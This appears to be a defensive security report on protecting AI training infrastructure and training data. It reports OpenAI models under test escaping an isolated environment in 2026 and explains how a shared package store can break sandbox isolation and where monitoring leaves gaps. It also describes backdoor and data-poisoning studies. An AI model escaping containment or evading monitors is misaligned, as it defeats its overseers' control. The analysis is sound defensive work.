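The argument for wider access is that agents can do more with it. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes asking an agent to assess the security of a personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour, partly by changing security settings in the control panel of the company that serves the site. A mistake there would have done little harm, but an agent with the same freedom over a training cluster could open it to the internet by changing one setting. Brockman advises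 other organisations to be more cautious, starting with a read-only scan of a single code repository, widening the agent's role as confidence grows, and keeping human review for consequential changes.

### Second approvals, logs and the ByteDance case

Even with least privilege, some people can still do great damage. A second person should therefore have to approve the most sensitive changes before they take effect. The insurer might require this for changes to the egress list, new administrator accounts, edits to the registry's approval records and changes to log retention. If many more kinds of change need approval, approvers will start to approve them without reading.

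The approval should be tied to a hash of the exact change, or the author can alter the change after the approver has read it. A coding agent and the person who started it should count as one person. A second person may not be available in an emergency at night, so the insurer could let one engineer act alone if the system alerts a manager at once and someone reviews the action the next day.

A case at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, shows why a company might want such checks on its own staff. In October 2024, the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with AI training tasks (Fortune, 2024). It then sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleged that the intern, a doctoral student, tampered with code in June and July out of dissatisfaction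 with how resources were allocated. Insurance Journal (2024) described the lawsuit as unusual for its target and size.

These are one side's allegations, and the scale of the damage is uncertain. ByteDance said the interference affected a research project but no official projects. It dismissed rumours of losses in the millions of dollars involving thousands of graphics processors, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*.

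The intern was accused of attacking integrity through a legitimate account, not of stealing anything, so rules against copying data out would have made no difference. RAND's control on who may start or change training might not have helped much either, since an intern on a research team usually needs to start training jobs. A more useful control would distinguish between a person's own jobs and other people's. A requirement could read: *nobody can change the code, data or settings of another person's job without that person's knowledge and a second approval.* The scheduler would record a hash of the code when the owner submits the job and run only code that matches it. The shared libraries that all the jobs load need the same protection.

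Sabotage of this kind is hard to recognise because training jobs often fail or give disappointing results for innocent reasons, so a team may spend weeks looking for a bug. If the laboratory with 100,000 chips discovered after two weeks that someone had corrupted its run on the first day, it would have lost 33.6 million chip-hours, or about $67 million at the same assumed price.

Logs are then the best way to find out what happened. The audit trail that ETSI requires of developers could omit changes to the scheduler or a firewall, so developers should log those too, along with who started each job and which version of the code it used. The logs should go to storage that the training environment's administrators can't alter. RAND recommends backup storage that nobody can change, especially for log data. It suggests keeping records of physical entry to computing facilities for 90 days, but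 a team that kept job logs for only that long could lose evidence of slow sabotage before anyone suspected it. A year would be safer, and such logs take up little space.

### What OpenAI required after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left an isolated environment and reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Fortune, 2026) and adopted stricter requirements for its research infrastructure (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

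OpenAI designed its new network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service "does not, by itself" give unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. A tester can check this by taking full control of one component and recording everything that component can reach. The company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time.

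The second group of requirements covers confined execution. Programs that run code written by a model now need a stronger sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the code can touch. OpenAI extends this to software that an attacker could compromise while it processes a model's outputs. For example, a program that grades a file produced by a model is not meant to run code from it, but a flaw in how the program reads the file could let an attacker take control of the program. An auditor cannot check whether a sandbox is "stronger", so a company that copies this requirement would have to specify what the sandbox must withstand.

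OpenAI is also automating its security tests by having its own models continuously attack the boundaries in simulation. By October it had used its strongest models for this work. Using the strongest models makes sense because a boundary that holds now may fail against a model trained a few months later. Even these models may miss weaknesses that their successors will find, so a passed test is reliable only for a short time.

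Monitoring is the most expensive control. Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. The company first required monitoring for reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success) and evaluations, when either involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the requirement covered all internal uses with tools by 18 November, and that the company concluded isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

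An alert is only useful if someone acts on it. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reported that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

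This is probably the requirement most worth copying, since it costs little and removes the temptation to let an expensive run continue while people argue. Half an hour may still be too long. OpenAI also allows itself up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitoring detects the activity, so a fast agent could have an hour to act. In the long term, OpenAI aims to make shutdown automatic for severe problems. That would make false alarms more expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, wrongly stopping a run on 100,000 chips wastes $200,000 an hour.

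The insurer needs few of these measures. Its model sorts letters and can't run code or use tools, so there is no reason to monitor its internal activity. The measures for confining execution and stopping activity become relevant if the insurer lets coding agents work on its systems.

### A package store that every isolated job needs

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 evaluation jobs, each in its own sandbox with no route to the internet or to the other jobs. They all need software libraries, so the laboratory lets each one connect to an internal package store. Every firewall rule is correct and every sandbox works. Whether the jobs are really separate depends on four premises:

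1. A job can affect whatever it can connect to. If it takes control of that thing, it can also affect whatever that thing can connect to.
2. Every job can connect to the package store.
3. The store can connect to the internet, because it has to fetch new packages.
4. Nobody can rule out an undiscovered flaw in the store's software.

Hostile code in one job might therefore reach the internet by taking over the store. It might also reach the other 999 jobs, since they all install what the store supplies. One flaw can connect all the jobs that the sandboxes were meant to keep apart. No firewall would raise an alarm, because each connection along the way is permitted.

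If each sandbox has a one in 1,000 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that two particular sandboxes both fail is one in a million. If all the sandboxes rely on the same store, and it has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, there is a one in 1,000 chance that every job loses its separation at once. Brockman writes that OpenAI is designing systems in which several independent controls would have to fail simultaneously for a catastrophe to occur. Two sandboxes that rely on the same store are not independent in this sense.

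Separate jobs can sometimes pass data to each other without exploiting a flaw. If they are allowed to upload files to a shared store, one job can leave a file there for another to read.

The laboratory can defend one store much better than 1,000 jobs, because it can update the store promptly, watch it closely and restrict its administrators. These measures are worth taking because they make a takeover less likely, but they don't reduce what an attacker would gain from one. To reduce that, the laboratory can run a separate copy of the store for each environment, so that an attacker who controls the evaluation copy can't use it to reach training. The copies will share any flaw in the software, however, so each one still needs to be harmless if it fails.

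It is better to make one of the premises false. The laboratory can make the second false by installing all the libraries before a job starts and giving the job no connection to a store. This takes little effort for the insurer, which runs the same pipeline every time, and is probably its best option. It would be slow for a laboratory whose researchers need different packages every day.

The laboratory can split its package store in two. A fetching program with internet access downloads and checks new packages, then publishes a fixed collection of them. A second program, with no internet access, serves that collection to the jobs and accepts no uploads. The second program must have no way to send anything back to the first, or the two would again act as a single store connected to the internet. Each job also compares its packages with a list of hashes signed by a different system, so that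 a compromised store can't give it altered ones. The hash check does not protect against a package that was already malicious when the fetching program downloaded it.

The requirement has to cover the services that isolated jobs share, and assume that a service has already failed: *an intruder with full control of any one service that isolated jobs share gains no route through it to the internet or another environment, and no way to read or change another job's data or code.* Requiring only that "each job runs in an isolated sandbox" would leave out these shared services. To produce evidence, a tester should start with administrator's rights on a copy of the service and attempt everything the requirement rules out, because a test from an ordinary account would only show that the service's own login works.

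To apply the requirement, the laboratory has to know which services its jobs share. The dependencies listed in its asset inventory should include the package store, log collector, secrets manager and login system. A log collector can usually meet the requirement if it only receives data. The scheduler can't, because its purpose is to start and stop other jobs. The login system can't either, because whoever controls it can impersonate anyone.

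If environments share a service, the laboratory needs a recorded exception to the separation rule and a second barrier that doesn't depend on that service. Each environment can have its own scheduler, which limits a takeover to that environment. Administrators can approve changes to the list of allowed outbound connections with physical security keys, which the firewall itself verifies, so that an intruder who controls the login system still can't open a route to the internet.

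## Sensitive data in notebooks and exploratory analysis

Network boundaries and account permissions limit who can reach the insurer's letters, but they have little effect on what a data scientist with valid access does with them. For example, the data scientist might display twenty letters in a notebook and send the notebook to a colleague.

Least privilege is hard to apply while the data scientist is still finding out which parts of the letters the model needs. Invented letters can show whether a program runs, but they often can't replace real ones because whoever writes them includes only patterns they already know about. Few people would think to write a parking complaint that mentions a collapsed ceiling in its last line.

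Exploratory work also creates extra copies of sensitive data. When the data scientist displays twenty letters in a notebook, they are saved in its file. GitGuardian's *How to handle secrets in Jupyter notebooks* warns that sensitive information can also remain in the notebook's history, metadata and automatic backups. The data scientist may keep a cached extract to save loading time and put a spreadsheet on a shared drive for a clerk to check. After a month, there may be six copies, and the claims department may know about only one of them.

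UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million British volunteers, had this problem on a much larger scale. From 2012 it let approved researchers download records without names. Its oversight committee reported that, by 2026, about 700 institutions whose agreements had ended had not confirmed deleting the data (UK Biobank, 2026). Scientific journals often require researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers accidentally published participants' records with it. Rocher and Morley, in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, count at least 80 legal takedown notices. One exposed file covered more than 400,000 people.

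### Classification and approval

Data classification means assigning each dataset a level that determines how people may handle it. An insurer, for example, could use three levels: public, internal and restricted. Letters containing customers' diagnoses would be restricted, and so would every file made from them until someone reviews it. Without that rule, an employee could send a spreadsheet called "summary" outside the company without realizing it contains diagnoses.

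Approval should specify a purpose, a dataset, the people involved and an end date, but it doesn't have to list every field in advance. The insurer could approve exploration in two steps. A data scientist first gets a random sample of 5,000 letters with nearly everything left in, then asks for the full 200,000 with only the fields that proved useful. A thief who broke in during the first step would get a fortieth of the letters. The method works less well for rare events, because a sample that size may contain only two or three of them.

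In *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, Inoue (2026) uses the UK Biobank case to argue that oversight has to continue after an organisation grants access. For the insurer, this could mean a short monthly review of what the data scientist has opened and whether it still fits the approved purpose.

### Controlled workspaces and output checks

The notebook should run in a workspace from which nobody can download or copy records. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025) points out that developers originally designed the widely used Jupyter notebooks for one person on one computer. Shared notebook servers now face common web attacks, and one flaw let a malicious notebook run an attacker's script when someone opened it. The workspace therefore also needs logins and prompt updates, and staff should treat a notebook from outside as an untrusted program.

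Results still have to leave the workspace, and someone has to check them. In 2024, UK Biobank moved most research to a platform that blocked downloads of the files it supplied. Researchers could still export their own results, and nobody checked whether the results contained participants' records. In April 2026, three listings on a Chinese marketplace offered UK Biobank data for sale. UK Biobank believes the people involved altered the records and exported them as results, and that nobody bought the data. In two cases, the lead researcher reported that someone outside the project had used a registered colleague's account.

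UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* allows researchers to download summary results, but not individual records or variables calculated for each person. Even a summary can reveal a count it was meant to hide. Suppose a table shows 47 claims from one village, including 44 for storm damage, and hides the number for cancer treatment because it is small. If there are no other categories, a reader can subtract to find that there were three cancer claims. UK Biobank therefore advises leaving hidden counts out of the total as well.

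In OpenSAFELY, a British system for research on health records, researchers submit a release request, which separate output checkers can approve or reject. UK Biobank estimated that manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is buying an automated system. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), a message to researchers from UK Biobank's chief executive, describes a plan to reopen the platform without downloads at first, then add limited manual checks, and introduce automated ones by early 2027. The insurer has a handful of data scientists, so one trained checker could probably review every file.

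Model weights count as results too, and they can contain memorised records. A checker can't find these records by opening the file, so a model needs an extraction test before it leaves the secure environment.

### Scanning notebooks and deleting copies

Notebooks leak secrets as well as personal data. The security company Wiz spent a month scanning thousands of public code repositories and found more working secrets in notebooks than in any other type of file. Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* describes a developer who correctly kept a key outside the code, then displayed the loaded settings, which saved the key in the notebook. Wiz did not choose the repositories systematically, so its figures don't show how common such leaks are. But of the leaked secrets that could harm a company, 56% were in employees' personal repositories, which a scan of the company's own repositories would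 miss.

The insurer could require that no notebook leave the workspace with saved results, secrets or personal data in it. A program would strip the results and scan the rest before anyone could share the file. Every month, an engineer would put a made-up customer's details and a dummy key in a test notebook and record whether the scanner blocked the notebook. Scanners find keys with a known format fairly easily, but they will miss some names in ordinary sentences.

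The scan has to cover old versions, because deleting a line from a notebook leaves it in the file's history. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* requires researchers to run a checking tool before they publish code, and UK Biobank searches the full history of published files within 24 hours. If a secret has leaked, the owner has to cancel it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) retested secrets that had leaked four years earlier and found that more than 64% still worked.

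Copies and access both need expiry dates. The workspace could delete every extract after 30 days unless its owner obtains a new approval, and end each person's access when the project ends. Copies outside the workspace are much harder to control. UK Biobank relied on institutions to confirm deletion and now plans to audit some of them. It also intends to refuse access to institutions that haven't confirmed deletion for finished projects.

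### The Microsoft exposure of 2020 to 2023

In July 2020, Microsoft AI researchers published image-recognition code on GitHub, with a link for downloading the models. The link gave access to the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the data included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

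The link also allowed visitors to change and delete files. An attacker could have added malicious code to the models, which other researchers would have downloaded from a source they trusted. The link was due to expire in October 2021, but someone extended it to October 2051. Wiz reported it on 22 June 2023, Microsoft disabled it two days later, and both companies disclosed the exposure that September.

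Microsoft (2023) found that the link had exposed no customer data. Its scanner had detected the link, but the company had wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. Administrators couldn't easily have found the link another way, because Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, kept no central record of such links.

*Storage that outsiders can reach must contain only files approved for publication, and outsiders must only be able to read them.* This requirement would have prevented the exposure. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for sharing, which would have limited the exposure to public models even if a link was badly configured. Read-only access would have protected those models from tampering. To show that the requirement is met, an engineer could open each published link from outside the company, then try to list other files and overwrite a dummy file.

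A shorter expiry date would have helped less. Microsoft recommends limiting such links to an hour, which suits a transfer between two programs, but a public download has to work for months. Researchers would therefore have kept renewing the link, exposing the same private files each time.

### Masking, pseudonymisation, anonymisation, synthetic data and differential privacy

The insurer can also make the data less revealing. Suppose its payments include these three, and a manager checks every payment of €5,000 or more. The aggregated column counts all payments in March. The synthetic rows are invented, so they don't correspond to the customers beside them.

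| Original | Masked | Pseudonymised | Aggregated | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg, account 55204471, €4,950, 3 March | Name and account hidden, €4,950, 3 March | P1, account A7, €4,950, 3 March | One of 212 payments of €4,500 to €4,999 | Leo Marsh, account 33017725, €4,720, 9 March |
| Tom Reyes, account 55204471, €4,980, 5 March | Name and account hidden, €4,980, 5 March | P2, account A7, €4,980, 5 March | One of 212 payments of €4,500 to €4,999 | Eva Lind, account 70915568, €265, 11 March |
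| Ivy Cole, account 88120936, €310, 5 March | Name and account hidden, €310, 5 March | P3, account A9, €310, 5 March | One of 1,840 payments under €500 | Max Holt, account 12486603, €890, 20 March |

**Masking** hides chosen values, which protects customers from a casual reader. But someone who knows that Anna Berg received €4,950 on 3 March can still find the row. Masking also hides the fact that two people were paid through the same account, just below the limit for a manager's check.

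**Pseudonymisation** replaces identifying values with reversible codes, so the data still shows which payments share an account. An ordinary hash would be a poor code because an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a thief could quickly hash them all. The insurer should compute the codes with a secret key, using the same key for every payment so that each account always gets the same code. Someone who recognises a combination of amounts and dates could still identify a customer.

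**Anonymisation** means changing data until nobody can reasonably link it to a person. Removing names is rarely enough. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes how a reporter used a volunteer's month and year of birth and details of a major operation to find their hospital diagnoses. The volunteer supplied those facts, but a relative or colleague might know them too. The aggregated column is much safer and still useful for budgeting, but it no longer shows who shares an account.

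The same data can be legally anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the EU's data protection regulators. The draft follows a court case in which an EU body gave the consultancy Deloitte coded survey responses and kept the key. William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* says the court accepted that coding can sometimes prevent a recipient from identifying people. The insurer can't use this argument for its own analysts because the company still holds the key, so Article 32 of the GDPR still applies to the coded payments. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026) adds that organisations should reassess anonymised data periodically, since AI may make identification easier.

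**Synthetic data** consists of invented records that imitate the statistics of real ones. It is good for testing programs, but a generator that has memorised real customers can reproduce them. UK Biobank tells researchers to build synthetic data from summary statistics, without using individual records, and doesn't accept real records with shuffled identifiers. Data built this way lacks any pattern the summaries leave out, so it would not contain the shared account unless someone already knew to include it.

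**Differential privacy** adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about whether any one person's data was included. NIST describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals. For any two datasets that differ only in one person's data, the probability of any set of results under one dataset can be at most e^ε times its probability under the other. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

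With ε = 0.5, the ratio is at most about 1.65. If each customer has at most one payment in the count, a standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 2. A count of 212 payments might then be published as 214, which is accurate enough for most purposes, but the same noise would make a count of 3 almost useless. Protection weakens as more answers are released. Twenty such answers have a combined ε of up to 10, which allows a ratio of about 22,000. NIST mentions that a vendor might promise software that makes re-identification impossible. A buyer should ask such a vendor for the total ε, and whether it protects a whole customer or only a single payment.

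### A fraud team that needs unmasked transactions

Suppose an insurer's fraud team wants to train a model on two million claim payments. The privacy officer offers a masked copy, but the team's analyst refuses it.

The analyst argues that masking removes the evidence of fraud. Criminals share bank accounts, change one letter of a name or write the same address three ways. They also change their methods, so the analyst can't list the useful fields in advance. Seeing real names can also protect honest customers, because an analyst who sees only codes may mistake a married couple with a joint account for a criminal ring.

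The privacy officer replies that nearly all of the two million payments are honest, and that many reveal an illness or a legal dispute. A full copy would be valuable to a thief and tempting to an employee curious about a neighbour. If "it might be useful" were a good enough reason to share data, any team could have any data. The officer adds that detecting a shared account requires knowing that two account numbers match, which analysts can see when codes replace the numbers.

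Masking names hides near matches, but an analyst may not need to read every name to find them. Codes preserve exact matches. For near matches, a program can compare the real values and give the analyst only the results, such as "these two addresses are 95% similar". UK Biobank does something comparable with precise home locations. It can release them in a separate project that nobody can link to the main dataset, where a researcher calculates pollution levels. UK Biobank then removes unique rows before adding the results to the main data.

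The analyst still needs to read some real records to discover new methods and check the model's suspicions. Both sides could accept this requirement:

*Fraud analysts work with coded payments. They may view real names, addresses and account numbers for at most 1,000 payments a month, in the restricted workspace and for a recorded reason. Access to each record ends after 30 days.*

Without the monthly limit, the team could set the model to flag half of all customers and then read their records. The workspace would enforce the limit and log each viewing, and every month the privacy officer would compare 50 randomly chosen viewings with the case files.

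The insurer can test whether limiting the analyst's access to real values causes too many frauds to be missed. An automated job trains one model on the real values and another on the codes and similarity scores, without showing anyone the records, then tests both on 400 known frauds kept out of training. If the first model catches 310 and the second 302 at the same rate of false alarms, the analyst has little reason to ask for more access. If the second catches only 200, the officer should approve further comparisons or a larger sample for a fixed period. This test can't measure how either model would handle a new method of fraud, so the team should reserve part of each month's 1,000 viewings for payments that neither model flagged.

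## Keeping training data free of tampering

Replacing names with codes and limiting who can view the data help protect the privacy of the insurer's customers, but these measures don't stop anyone from changing what a model learns. If a labeller marks 250 urgent letters as routine, the model may learn to delay similar letters, even though no data has leaked.

A training set has data integrity if every item reaches the training run as the organisation collected it, apart from authorised and recorded changes. Integrity does not guarantee accuracy, since a letter in which a customer lied about a flood still has integrity if nobody has tampered with it.

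### Poisoning, error, bias and drift

Suppose the insurer discovers that its training set marks 300 letters about burst pipes as routine. A contractor may have mislabelled them on purpose, which is data poisoning, or a clerk may have misread the instructions, which is an error. The claims department may always have answered tenants more slowly than homeowners, so the labels accurately reflect an unfair practice, which is bias. Or the labels may have been right until last year, when the insurer promised to answer every burst-pipe claim within a day. This is drift, a growing gap between the data and current conditions.

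The 300 labels look the same in all four cases, so the insurer needs to know who applied them, when, and under which instructions. The cause affects how much harm to expect. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that large models tolerate a lot of random noise, but a tiny amount of malicious data can produce targeted mistakes. A poisoner chooses examples that all push the model the same way, and may have planted more of them elsewhere. Until the records show an innocent cause, the insurer should set aside everything the same account labelled.

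Some people who try to corrupt training data state their intent publicly. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, gives website owners faulty material to feed to the crawlers that collect web pages for AI companies. Its organisers said they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*.

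### Where someone can alter the data

Large laboratories train models on data from the public web, where an attacker may own some of the pages. Carlini and colleagues described two ways to exploit this, one of which uses expired domain names. Many image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the pictures later. When a site's domain name expired, anyone could buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

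The other method used Wikipedia, which copies its articles for public download on a predictable schedule. If someone vandalised an article just before it was copied, the bad text would stay in the copy permanently, even if editors repaired the live page an hour later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles, assuming no limit on the number of edits. They did not poison any data themselves, and they looked for signs that anyone had used expired domains to poison data but found none.

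By 2026, deliberately bad text had reached training data, though on a small scale. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public web archive used to build many training datasets, and found 564 distinct documents from three sites that set out to obstruct AI crawlers. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain. Most of the others came from a trap that wastes crawlers' time with endless nonsense. They also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a published training dataset, and found one page from that trap.

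An attacker can tamper with training data without owning a website, because many pages accept comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues simulated this on stored copies of web pages in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They found comments on 3.4% of pages. About 72% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality pages. Together, these figures give a success rate of about 0.13%, so placing 250 comments in a dataset would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages.

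The insurer's training data is also vulnerable to tampering at other points. A supplier's employee could alter the annotated medical reports before delivery. A labeller can change what the model learns from a letter by mislabelling it, without editing its text. Anyone with write access to the stored data can edit it after it has passed every check.

User feedback is the easiest source of training data to overlook. If claims clerks can correct the model's sorting and their corrections go into next month's training set, each correction is a label that nobody has reviewed. Customers' letters also go into training, so the insurer could cap the number from any one customer in each dataset. This should work fairly well because a customer would have to buy a second policy to get a second identity, but it would work badly for a free chatbot, where one person can open hundreds of accounts.

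### The 250-document study

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against the view that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Researchers used to express the amount of poison needed this way, which implied that the largest models were the safest, because most attackers couldn't supply that share of an enormous dataset.

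Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on the standard amount of text, about 20 tokens per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and ran every combination three times.

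Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the phrase appeared, then produce gibberish. The team measured the effect with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable text is. A perplexity increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest one.

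The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the insurer's situation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

The result has important limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. The largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than today's most capable models. The experiments did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but how much depended on how the team had planted it.

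Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that an attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the dataset. It also argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, since the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. Developers can use that advantage only if they have kept the data and can search it.

### What later experiments add

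Later work suggests that some backdoors survive further training on clean data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the initial training data of models with up to 4 billion weights, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. When poison made up 0.1% of the text, the backdoor survived, and it was stronger in larger models. The effect was weak with 2,500 poisoned documents. In the single training run that tested this amount, the agent ran the attacker's command on 1.4% of test prompts.

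Graf and colleagues got a more reassuring result. They taught models to prefer one company's products over a rival's, and later training removed more than 85% of the effect in their two largest models, though the largest had only 1.3 billion weights. They also tested a different kind of behaviour, which may explain much of the disagreement. Ordinary assistant training probably affects how a model compares products, but it may never change a response that depends on a rare trigger.

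The number of poisoned examples doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous they are. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model several times with the same number of poisoned examples. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-weight model needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion.

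None of these experiments repeats the 250-document test on a larger model, so they don't show that 250 documents would compromise a leading laboratory's next model, or that fewer would be safe. They are still a good reason to stop writing requirements as percentages. A policy that tolerates 0.01% unverified material in a dataset of a billion documents allows 100,000 unverified documents.

### Sources, hashes and frozen versions

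The insurer should record where each letter came from and when, as ETSI recommends for public data, along with the account that labelled it and any program that converted it. It can then remove a compromised supplier's items and keep the rest.

A hash computed when data arrives can reveal later changes only to the data it covers. The publishers of LAION-5B, a very large image dataset, released hashes of the web addresses and captions, but Carlini and colleagues note that these did not protect the images. The insurer would make a similar mistake if it hashed only the letters. It should hash each letter on arrival, then hash the letter and its label together once a labeller has finished.

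Someone also has to check the downloaded files against the hashes. Two older face datasets came with hashes of their pictures, but nearly all the programs for downloading them ignored the hashes. After the researchers contacted the owners of the affected datasets, six gained proper hashes, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them.

Strict checking can discard a lot of harmless data when the data is still on other people's websites. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Rejecting the other 1.8 million would have removed many pictures whose owners had only resized or re-encoded them. A developer can avoid this loss by keeping its own copy from the day of collection, if copyright, privacy law and its storage budget allow.

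A hash can't help if an item was already bad when it arrived, but delaying the release of copies can help, at least for sites with active editors. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia hold each copy temporarily and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that editors reverse about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. For the wider web, Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates and treating new user comments as higher risk.

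Separate accounts for each pipeline step already limit who can write to the insurer's dataset. The import program's account should also be unable to change letters after adding them, and the labelling tool's account should be able to write only labels. When someone corrects a label, the system should save a new version of the dataset, keep the old one, and record who made the change and why. A second person should approve bulk relabelling, as with code changes. The threshold for approval should apply to each person's monthly total, because an insider could avoid a limit of 100 labels at a time by changing 99 a day.

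The insurer could combine these measures in one requirement: *a training run starts only from a frozen dataset version in which every letter and label matches its recorded hash.* These hashes, like those of model files, belong in storage that the dataset's administrators can't edit. To show that the check works, an engineer could change one label in a test copy each month and keep the log of the blocked run. A tampered software library could still alter the letters when the program loads them after the check, so the training code also needs protection.

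### What a random check can find

Restricting access does nothing about poison that arrives through a permitted route, so someone has to look at the data itself. Suppose a laboratory has a billion documents, 250 of which are bad. If reviewers check a random fraction *f* of the documents, the probability that their sample includes at least one bad document is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^250

Reading 0.1% of the documents, or one million, gives a probability of about 22%. Reading 1%, or ten million, raises it to about 92%. At one minute per document and 1,700 working hours a year, the smaller check would take one person about ten years and the larger one nearly a hundred.

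Reviewers may also read a bad document without recognising it as harmful. They can't spot a false claim in fluent prose as easily as gibberish. If they recognise only one in ten of the bad documents they read, the chance that the 1% check finds any falls from 92% to 22%.

The formula depends only on the fraction checked and the number of bad items, so the size of the dataset affects only how much work the check takes. If 250 of the insurer's 200,000 letters have malicious labels, a 1% check again has about a 92% chance of including at least one. Here 1% is only 2,000 letters, which one clerk could read in about a week.

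A clerk can check a label by labeling the same letter without seeing the original label, then comparing the two. But if two careful clerks differ on 5% of letters, checking about 2,000 letters will produce about 100 innocent disagreements and only two or three caused by tampering, with no way to tell them apart.

The same week of work is far more effective if the insurer records who labelled each letter. Suppose a new contractor labelled 10,000 letters, including all 250 bad ones. If the clerk takes all 2,000 letters from that contractor's work, about 50 will have bad labels, and the clerk should find nearly 150 disagreements instead of the expected 100. That difference is too large to be explained by chance. The insurer could require this check before accepting any new supplier's first delivery. It could also mix in letters whose correct labels it already knows, without telling the labellers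 which they are.

### Filters and trusted data

Automated filters can scan an entire dataset, but most of them check the form of the data rather than whether it is correct. Zhang and colleagues collected poisoned code from Poison Fountain and ran it through a published set of training-data filters. The filters accepted 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of real code from public repositories, even though two-thirds of the poisoned files in a hand-checked sample contained errors. The researchers did not train a model on the poisoned code, so its effect on a model is unknown.

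The researchers recommend checking whether the code works and whether factual claims are true, which takes much more effort than checking form. They also suggest watching online communities that discuss such tools, because people there had publicly disclosed all three sites whose output the researchers traced in the archive. A laboratory can block a disclosed site without recognising its pages by their content.

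Filters for fine-tuning data have the same weakness. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones and tested several methods of detecting unusual text. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary material on the right subject, so the methods couldn't measure anything unusual about them. Filters are still worth running to catch spam, corrupted files and crude attacks, but passing them is weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

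The insurer could also test how new data affects a model. Two senior clerks could label 2,000 letters independently and settle their disagreements. The insurer would then store this trusted set where no labeller or supplier can reach it. For each new batch, the pipeline would train one model with the batch and one without, then compare both on the trusted set. If the model trained with the batch misses more burst-pipe emergencies, the insurer should investigate before accepting the batch.

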